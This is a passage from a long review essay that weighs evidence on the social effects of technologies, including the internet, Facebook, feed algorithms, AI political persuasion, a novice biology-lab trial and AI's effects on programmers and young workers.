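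The paperless office is the best-known of the failed predictions. In the 1970s, office experts expected screens to replace paper within a couple of decades. *As We May Remember* (Robbin, Lamb and colleagues, 2006), an account of Kling's ideas, says that offices produced more paper instead. Cheap printers let anyone print an email or a draft in seconds. People also had good reasons to want paper, since they could spread it over a desk, scribble on it and pass it around a meeting. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper, who wrote a 2001 book on the myth of the paperless office, reported that paper use rose by about 40 percent on average when an organisation introduced email.

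After 2001, however, screens improved, people started carrying them to meetings, and banks and governments began to accept documents that had never been on paper. Office paper use in rich countries has fallen a long way since then. Forecasters in the 1970s had predicted this fall, but paper use rose for about thirty years first. Critics who cite the paperless office as a failed prediction are right that the forecasters got the date wrong, but the example no longer shows that the technology could not do what people said it would.

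### How people choose their examples

Critics of technological predictions can cite the paperless office, and defenders can cite the people who expected the internet to ruin newspapers. Both examples are real, but each side tends to collect the cases that suit it. Suppose 40 of 100 old forecasts about the social effects of technology came true. Critics could list ten failures and defenders ten successes, but they could do the same if 15 or 85 had come true, so we can't tell from such lists how often these forecasts succeed.

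The sceptics have made wrong predictions too. Robbin and colleagues, who knew and admired Kling, write that many of his predictions about computers failed. He often imagined the future as the present with a little more of everything, and missed changes that built on one another. They suggest that he may have been overcorrecting for other scholars' determinism. People seldom cite these failures, perhaps because a forecast that little will change is less memorable than a forecast that paper will disappear.

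Scholars also usually choose to study technologies that were followed by dramatic events. Europe's press is famous because the Reformation followed it. Korean printers were using cast metal type by 1377, more than seventy years before Gutenberg, but mostly in small editions for the court and monasteries, and books remained scarce. Looking only at Europe to learn how movable type affects a society means studying the place where it had the largest effect.

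The studies of printing and radio are less prone than most to this kind of selection within each case. Dittmar and Rubin covered hundreds of cities, including those where the press seemed to have no effect, and Adena and colleagues reported the places where Nazi propaganda backfired. But the cases of Gutenberg, Hitler and RTLM are not a random sample from the history of communication, so while they are good evidence that a new medium can do great harm, they don't reliably show how often this happens.

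A fairer test would choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on their effects. For example, a historian could take every communication technology that reached half of American households in the twentieth century and look up what people had predicted for each one. This would include the telephone and the video recorder, which neither side of the argument about AI often mentions.

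## Evidence from the internet and social media

Researchers were already surveying people regularly when the internet spread, so they could look for changes after people got access to it. In the 1990s many people predicted that the internet would isolate its users and many others predicted that it would spread democracy, and both predictions looked right for a while.

### Lonely users in Pittsburgh

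*Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, seemed to confirm that the internet made people lonely. The researchers gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection in 1995 and 1996 and followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. The more people used the internet, the less they talked to their families, the more their social circles shrank, and the lonelier and more depressed they became. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people mainly used the internet to communicate, which usually does them good.

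The finding made headlines. According to *The Internet, 1995-2000*, such worries persuaded foundations and governments to spend millions of dollars counteracting the internet's supposed harms, often without sound knowledge of them.

Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, analysed surveys from 208 people from the same project, some of whom had by then been online for almost three years. Most of the harm had disappeared. Heavy users no longer had smaller social circles or talked less to their families. Loneliness had risen with internet use in the first period but not in the second, and depressive symptoms had risen and then fallen. Only the increase in stress remained.

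The families may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet may have improved. Kiesler and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they point out that the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. In 1995 a teenager in Pittsburgh who spent the evening online was mostly talking to strangers, and by 1998 she could talk to her friends. If this growth is the reason, the internet's effect on a person depended on how many other people had it.

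The researchers also followed a new group of people who had recently bought a computer or a television. (*Internet Paradox Revisited*, the journal article, gives the number as 406, and the earlier version gives it as 446.) They tried to run an experiment by offering free internet service to half the households that had bought computers and $225 to the other half. But within six months 84 percent of the households without free service had got internet access anyway, so the researchers had to compare heavy users with light ones. Heavy users generally did better. They saw more of their friends and family and trusted people more, although they were also more stressed and knew less about Pittsburgh. The benefits went mainly to extraverts, while introverts who used the internet a lot became lonelier, as the amplification thesis predicts.

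Neither study could detect a *society-wide effect*, the difference between a society with a technology and the same society without it. Both compared a few hundred volunteers in Pittsburgh with each other, so they would have missed any change the internet made to life for everybody in the city, including people who never went online. Still, the follow-up is a good reason to distrust early measurements of a new technology's effects.

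### Protest and trust in government

In March 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. China went on to build the world's most elaborate system of online censorship. The hope that the internet would weaken authoritarian governments revived during the Arab uprisings of 2010 to 2012, when protesters organised on Facebook and some writers called the internet a "liberation technology". Pessimists such as Evgeny Morozov replied that it also made propaganda and surveillance easier. Egypt was back under military control within three years of its uprising.

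Russia provides a closer test. Pavel Durov founded the social network VK while he was in St Petersburg, and it spread early to the home cities of people who had been students there with him. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova used this chance variation to compare cities with many VK users to cities with fewer. They estimated that 10 percent more users in a city raised the number of people at the 2011 protests by about 19 percent. But VK also increased support for the government, so the optimists and the pessimists were both partly right. The researchers concluded that VK had made protests easier to organise without turning people against the Kremlin.

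The widest study is *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019). Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first on which people could browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. The study combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compared the change in opinion in regions that gained coverage with the change over the same years in regions that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. In an average region, 39 percent of the population gained access over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6 points.

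Guriev and colleagues found no sign that trust in government was falling before 3G coverage arrived, as it would have been if phone companies had built networks first in places that were already turning against the government. They got similar results when they used lightning, which damages equipment and so slows network construction for reasons unrelated to politics. The older 2G networks, which carried texts but hardly any internet, did not reduce trust. 3G also did not reduce people's confidence in their local police, whom they could judge without going online.

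So access did have an average effect of its own, which is a problem for the view that technology matters only through its context. But the effect varied widely between countries. Where the government censored the internet, 3G had no effect on trust, although people there went online too. Where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, trust fell further than average. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised trust.

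Guriev and colleagues explain these differences by assuming that people learn from what they read. Suppose a voter thinks her government awards 30 percent of its contracts corruptly. She will trust the government less if she learns online that the true figure is 50 percent, and more if she learns that it is 10 percent. The same technology can therefore lower trust in one country and raise it in another, even when readers in both are honest and attentive. One testable prediction of this theory is that a single scandal should matter more in a fairly clean country, where people don't expect one, and the data support it.

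The theory doesn't explain what happened in European elections. 3G coverage in the average European region rose from 37 to 90 percent of the population. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points and raised that of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing. If voters were just learning that their governments were bad, any opposition party should have benefited. A forecaster in 2007 who knew exactly what a smartphone could do might have guessed that governing parties would lose votes, but she would have needed to know a lot about European politics to guess who would gain them.

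The study compares whole regions, so its estimate includes the effect on people who heard about a scandal from a neighbour with a phone. But like Dittmar's comparison of cities with and without presses, it misses any effect shared by all the places it compares, so the effect on a whole country could be larger than the estimate.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) asked whether Facebook contributed to violence against them. Their 2019 draft used records of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson, in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They measured national hostility each week by the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that let the public post there and set no explicit rules against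 hateful comments. They then checked whether, when these posts increased, attacks rose more in places where a larger share of residents used the page.

Müller and Schwarz compare a week of high hostility with a week of low hostility in two cities whose use of the AfD's page differs about as much as Bochum's and Hannover's. The extra attacks in the city that uses the page more amount to 35 percent of the average rate. This correlation might exist because people who follow the page live in places that would be violent anyway.

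Müller and Schwarz tested whether Facebook itself played a part by looking at weeks when people could not use it. Facebook had major outages in about nine of the 111 weeks, and hundreds of local internet outages cut off particular places. During these outages, high national hostility no longer went with extra attacks in places where Facebook use was heavy. If attacks had caused the posts, rather than the reverse, a Facebook outage should have reduced the posts but not the attacks. The link was also weaker in weeks when the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship drew attention away from refugees. It remained when Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use by the number of local Nutella fans on the site, who presumably had no particular politics.

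Nine weeks of outages is a small sample. An outage also stops people from using Facebook to arrange an attack, so we can't tell from the result whether the posts made people angrier or just helped people who were already angry to organize. Müller and Schwarz think social media spreads hatred that has other sources, and they don't claim that it causes attacks "out of thin air". Similarly, Nazi radio was most effective in districts that were already hostile to Jews.

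The study also can't show how many attacks Facebook caused across Germany, because it misses any effect that was the same everywhere.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. It compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet.

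Braghieri and colleagues' main estimate is that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the range to about the 53rd percentile. This is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered most. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, but their beliefs about peers' use of other drugs didn't change, which fits what people were posting at the time. The researchers infer that Facebook harmed students mainly by letting them compare their own social lives with everyone else's.

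This study comes closer than the others to measuring a platform's effect on a community. Most students at a college joined within a short time, so the estimate includes how each student was affected by her friends' use, and even the effects on students who never signed up. If people stopped knocking on each other's doors because they could send a message, the survey would also capture the loneliness of students who missed those visits.

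The statistician Dean Eckles praised this feature in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), but he wasn't convinced by the result. Facebook reached Harvard, Duke and similar universities first and many community colleges last. The result therefore depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at Harvard as at a community college. Students at the first colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health than students at the last, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook.

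The result depends on both groups. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), which is compatible with both the original figure and no effect. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping these colleges could understate the effect, since their students had Facebook for longest and may have been more vulnerable to it. That could be true, but it doesn't remove Eckles's worry that vulnerable students might have been getting worse for other reasons. The evidence that early Facebook harmed students is only suggestive.

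The evidence from Braghieri and colleagues also concerns a very different product. In 2004 Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts chosen by an algorithm, and the harm they describe would not have needed one.

### Leaving Facebook, or changing the feed

Randomised experiments avoid Eckles's objection because they assign the treatment by chance. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and two co-authors paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The experiment included about 1,700 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102 or less.

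People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, their political views became less polarised, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. This is close to the figure from the college study, but the two studies used different measures of well-being, and the people who left Facebook left while nearly everyone they knew was still on it.

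For the 2020 presidential election, academics worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, on much larger experiments. They published three in 2023, which changed people's feeds for three months, and a fourth in 2024.

| What the researchers changed | Number of users | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on political polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the newest posts first, in place of the algorithm's choices | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Less time on the platform, but more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources | None they could detect |
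| Removed posts that other users had reshared | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, and less knowledge of the news | None they could detect |
| Cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less uncivil language, and more posts from the other side | None they could detect |
| Paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram | Less political activity, mostly online | Close to zero |

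These are the best-designed experiments on the subject, and they count against a common story that algorithms make people extreme by showing them extreme posts. The experiments changed people's feeds a great deal but hardly changed their opinions. However, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta took emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation in everybody's feed. For part of the experiment, then, the researchers were comparing a new feed with a version of the old one that contained less misinformation than usual.

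In 2025 Allcott and many of the same researchers reported that deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election improved people's scores on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved them by 0.041. People who are about to vote may find social media more upsetting than usual, so the effect at other times could be even smaller.

### Why one person's feed can't show what a platform does to a society

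These results don't establish that Facebook has little effect on American politics, however large the experiment. Suppose a person's hostility to the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends both on whether she uses a platform and on whether everybody else does. The numbers below are invented.

| | Nobody else uses the platform | Everybody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use it | 40 | 48 |
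| She uses it | 41 | 49 |

An experimenter who pays her to leave compares 49 with 48 and finds an effect of 1 point. But a country without the platform would be in the top left cell and a country with it in the bottom right, so the society-wide effect is 9 points. If we write *Y*(own use, others' use) for her hostility, with 1 for use and 0 for none, then:

*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] + [*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)]

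The experiment measures the first bracket, the *individual-level effect*. The second bracket is the effect of other people's use on someone who stays off the platform. An experiment that changes one user at a time can't measure this effect, because all its participants, including the control group, live in a society where everybody else is on the platform. Recruiting a million participants instead of 23,000 would only make the estimate of the first bracket more precise.

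The second bracket could easily be large. A politician who finds that insults get more attention online may start using them in speeches and on television. A local newspaper may close because its advertisers have moved to Facebook. Both changes affect people who deactivated their accounts as well as people who kept them.

The effect a technology has on individual users can also disappear when everyone uses it. If an app tells its users about cheap flats an hour before anyone else, people who are given it in an experiment will find flats much faster. But if there are 40 flats and 100 people looking, giving the app to all 100 still leaves 60 without a flat. An individual-level effect can therefore be much larger or smaller than the society-wide one, or have the opposite sign. The results from 2020 are compatible with Facebook having badly damaged American politics, and also with its having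 had no effect. Platforms can't cite small individual effects as proof that they are harmless, but critics can't treat the lack of a society-wide measurement as evidence of harm either.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram. If other students stayed, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But students would on average have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including them, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many of them were using a product they wished didn't exist, because being the only person without it was worse. The experiment measures what students want rather than what the apps do to them, and college students may feel this pressure more than most people. But it shows that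 individual users' choices can badly mislead us about what a product is worth to the whole group.

A better test changes whole communities at once, as Facebook's arrival at colleges did. A company could in principle switch off its algorithm in randomly chosen cities for a year and compare them with the rest. The comparison would capture effects that spread through friends and local newspapers, though not through national politicians. Australia's government began requiring platforms in December 2025 to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, which affects whole classrooms together. But the rule took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers have to compare Australian children with children elsewhere, whose lives may be changing for other reasons.

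### Newer experiments on X

Two recent studies of X, formerly Twitter, qualify the finding that feeds don't affect even individual users. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote software that reordered people's feeds in their own browsers, so the researchers didn't need the company's permission. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers saw either more or fewer posts expressing hatred of the other party or hostility to democratic rules. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by about the same amount. The effect is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in these feelings across the country. The study may have found an effect where the 2020 experiments didn't because it targeted hostile posts instead of changing the order of everything.

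Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions, for instance on the criminal investigations into Trump. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift in the opposite direction.

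This seems to be because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The Facebook experiments took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, so if its effects last, removing it for three months won't reveal them. But neither kind of feed significantly changed how much users on X disliked the other party, so the new study doesn't contradict the earlier ones about polarisation. Like them, both experiments on X changed individual feeds, so neither could detect a society-wide effect.

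### Democracies and autocracies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. People who used digital media more tended to take part in politics more and learn more about it, a pattern researchers often found in autocracies and new democracies. Researchers also linked digital media use to less trust in government, more support for populists and more polarisation, and these links were stronger in established democracies.

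This supports the sociotechnical account, since similar platforms were associated with different results under different governments. But many of the articles report only correlations, and the review mostly compares the direction of effects without estimating their size. Studies of individuals also don't measure effects on a society as a whole, even when hundreds of them are combined. Researchers have also studied different questions in different places. Those who work on autocracies are likely to ask about protest, and those who work on the United States about polarisation, so part of the contrast could reflect the questions they chose.

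Guriev and colleagues used the same survey questions in every country, so their results are better evidence that the setting changes the effect. The results also make it harder to interpret falling trust, which the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counts as a probable harm to democracy. If ministers steal and a voter stops trusting them after reading about it on her phone, she has learned something true, and any gain for democracy depends on whether she can vote them out.

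## Evidence from AI in elections, laboratories and workplaces

Economists measured the effects of printing after five centuries, and those of Facebook's arrival at colleges after more than a decade. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, became popular only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some of its effects on society may not have had time to appear. But researchers have tested what AI can do in political persuasion, biology and office work, and have traced some of the consequences.

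### Delayed effects and missing effects

Suppose a law firm buys an AI tool that drafts contracts three times faster, but the partners still check every draft. A year later, the firm is completing no more contracts than before. Perhaps the partners are a bottleneck, and output will rise once they hire more people to check drafts. Or perhaps the firm's clients need only 200 contracts a year, and output will never rise. The first year's figures would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the tool's effect on output is delayed or absent.

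A researcher can separate the two by naming the obstacle in advance. If checking is the obstacle, firms with more partners per contract should already be completing more contracts. Paul David named an obstacle when he blamed factory layouts for the slow effect of electricity, and other people could check whether rebuilt factories did better. If someone answers every disappointing result by saying that the effect is still coming, but never says what is delaying it, no evidence could contradict the claim.

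A study can also miss an effect that already exists, because it has too few participants or measures the wrong thing.

### AI and the elections of 2024

Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed the results of the British, French and European elections it examined. Some commentators had expected AI to cause chaos in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. The article describes one of several incidents, in which automated phone calls to as many as 20,000 voters in New Hampshire used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting.

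Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, try to explain why so little happened. A false story can affect an election only if somebody produces it, voters notice it, and it persuades them. AI mainly helps with production, which was already easy. Even without AI, a propagandist can take an old photograph out of context or slow down a video to make a politician seem drunk. Voters' attention is much scarcer than false stories, and most people get their news from a few sources they know. People who read a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it.

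Simon and Altay also doubt that campaigns persuade many people. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with very little effect.

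This sociotechnical argument is better than just saying that context matters, because it includes a specific obstacle. But it relies mostly on research into older kinds of campaigning. Simon and Altay thought that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and suggested that models might be most persuasive when the facts were on their side. Newer experiments have weakened both claims.

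### Beating the debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the British government's AI Security Institute, asked participants how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and answered the question again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

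| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after coaching on how the AI had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

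The faster AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slower one about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up. This is evidence against Simon and Altay's suggestion that the truth gives AI an advantage.

In a final experiment, either AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. So AI can persuade people to take a small action as well as to change their opinions, at least in text conversations between strangers.

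### From a changed opinion to a changed result

Hackenburg and colleagues found a 13-point shift in agreement with a single policy, which doesn't show that AI can move an election by 13 points. They didn't test whether anyone changed their vote, and someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 53 may still vote for the party she has always voted for. They also paid their participants, who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters will give a campaign that long without being paid.

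Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared. This is only partly reassuring, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before polling day.

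An invented example shows how the experiment relates to an election result. In an election with a million voters, a campaign gets 2 percent of them, or 20,000 people, to talk to its AI, and 5 percent of those, or 1,000 people, switch to its candidate from the main rival. Each switch takes a vote from the rival and adds one to the candidate, so the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If the rival runs an equally effective AI campaign, the two effects cancel out. To erase a 3-point lead, the campaign would need 15,000 switches, which at the same rate would take conversations with 300,000 people, or 30 percent of voters.

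The change in the margin depends on the number of people reached multiplied by the share who switch their vote. Hackenburg and colleagues have good evidence that AI can raise something like the share who switch, while Simon and Altay argue mainly about the number reached. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness.

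The 0.2-point change in this example would decide a very close election, but nobody looking at the results afterwards would notice it. The 2024 findings are therefore strong evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one.

Simon and Altay's point about attention is also weaker for chatbots, because people go to chatbots themselves, whereas a campaign has to find voters. Still, in a 2024 multi-country survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information, and 27 percent trusted it for that purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They worry that the companies that make the models could decide which positions the models argue for. A company that did this would already have an audience, and an opposing campaign might have no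 comparable way to respond.

### AI in the campaigns of 2026

By 2026 some campaigns had started using AI in roughly the way the experiment tested. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. One of these reports is a 2026 case study by the company Convos about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. In August, Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people were using chatbots to find and create election information.

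These reports are evidence of access and use, the middle steps of a threat model, but we can't tell from them how many votes changed. A campaign could measure that by offering AI conversations in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the vote totals there with those in other precincts, since officials publish precinct totals even though individual ballots are secret. But if the effect is about 0.2 points, the campaign would need a very large number of precincts to distinguish it from chance.

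### Novices in a laboratory

Dario Amodei fears that an AI model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this as closely as they safely could in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

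Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
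| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Nearly everybody failed, so the comparison depends on the nine people who succeeded. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have come out ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

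There were some signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

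The trial is therefore not evidence of delay or of the absence of an effect. Its most useful result is the upper limit, which makes a huge benefit from those models unlikely. The earlier illustration assumed that AI would multiply the number of people capable of a biological attack by a thousand. With a factor of 1.4 instead, the expected rate would rise only from one attempt every 330 years to about one every 240.

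### Why the screen and the bench gave different answers

AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A threat modeller who had seen only that study would have expected the AI group in the laboratory to do much better than it did.

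Records of participants' work suggest some reasons for the gap. To assemble DNA, they had to choose the right fragments and chemicals from a long list. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right items, because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like better than a written description does. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

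Some of these obstacles may not last. Most of the models were from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived when the trial had about two weeks left. All three companies have since released much more capable models. Fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the problems that held participants back. Novices may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. It would be wrong to cite the 5.2 percent as evidence about current models, but the trial doesn't show how much better a novice would do with them.

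The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. But an attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, or a friend who had studied biology. The trial tested only laboratory work, so the later steps in Amodei's scenario, including whether anyone would try, depend on other arguments.

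### More code, but not many more programs

Software is a good place to look for economic effects because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools. The first suggested the next few words of code, the second wrote code alongside the programmer, and the third could work on a task alone. The table gives their estimates for programmers who had adopted all three.

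| What they measured | Amount after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes ready for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent increase in commits led to only a 30 percent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which is low and means that one can't easily replace the other.

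A simplified version of their model shows how much that matters. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human reviewing, both starting at 1, and suppose the two are equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is:

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even if AI could write unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 percent. But if code increased 2.8-fold and reviewing also became 50 percent faster, so that *H* was 1.5, output would rise by 80 percent.

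This looks like a delay, possibly caused by reviewing. If so, releases should rise as AI takes over more of the later stages, and there is some sign of this. The first generation of tools, which only helped people write code, raised releases by 10 percent, and all three generations together raised them by 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues made these estimates by comparing each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, not by running a randomised experiment. Someone may start using AI because she is about to begin a big project, and would have written more code anyway. The researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and tried the same method on tools without AI, which makes this explanation less likely. They also mention a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent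 slower.

The evidence on people who use software is harder to interpret. New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. A third possibility is that people have limited time for apps, in which case total use may never rise much, however good the apps become. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where some of the benefit could be.

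### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which the share of American workers using AI was approaching 50 percent. That is fast for such a new technology, but this figure doesn't measure how many employers have reorganised their work around AI. A worker who uses a chatbot to tidy up her emails has adopted AI, in the sense of Narayanan and Kapoor's third stage, even if her company operates exactly as it did before.

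The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, show no sign of mass job losses. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

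Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Relative to its starting level, employment in the more exposed group therefore ended about 19 percent lower than in the less exposed group. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers had hired fewer young people into the exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them and did not appear where they mostly use it to improve their own work.

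This is what we might expect if AI were starting to replace beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI is the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer a different explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and remote work spread during the pandemic, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Employers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI seemed to reduce the hiring of junior workers when they considered it alone, but when they considered AI and remote work together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

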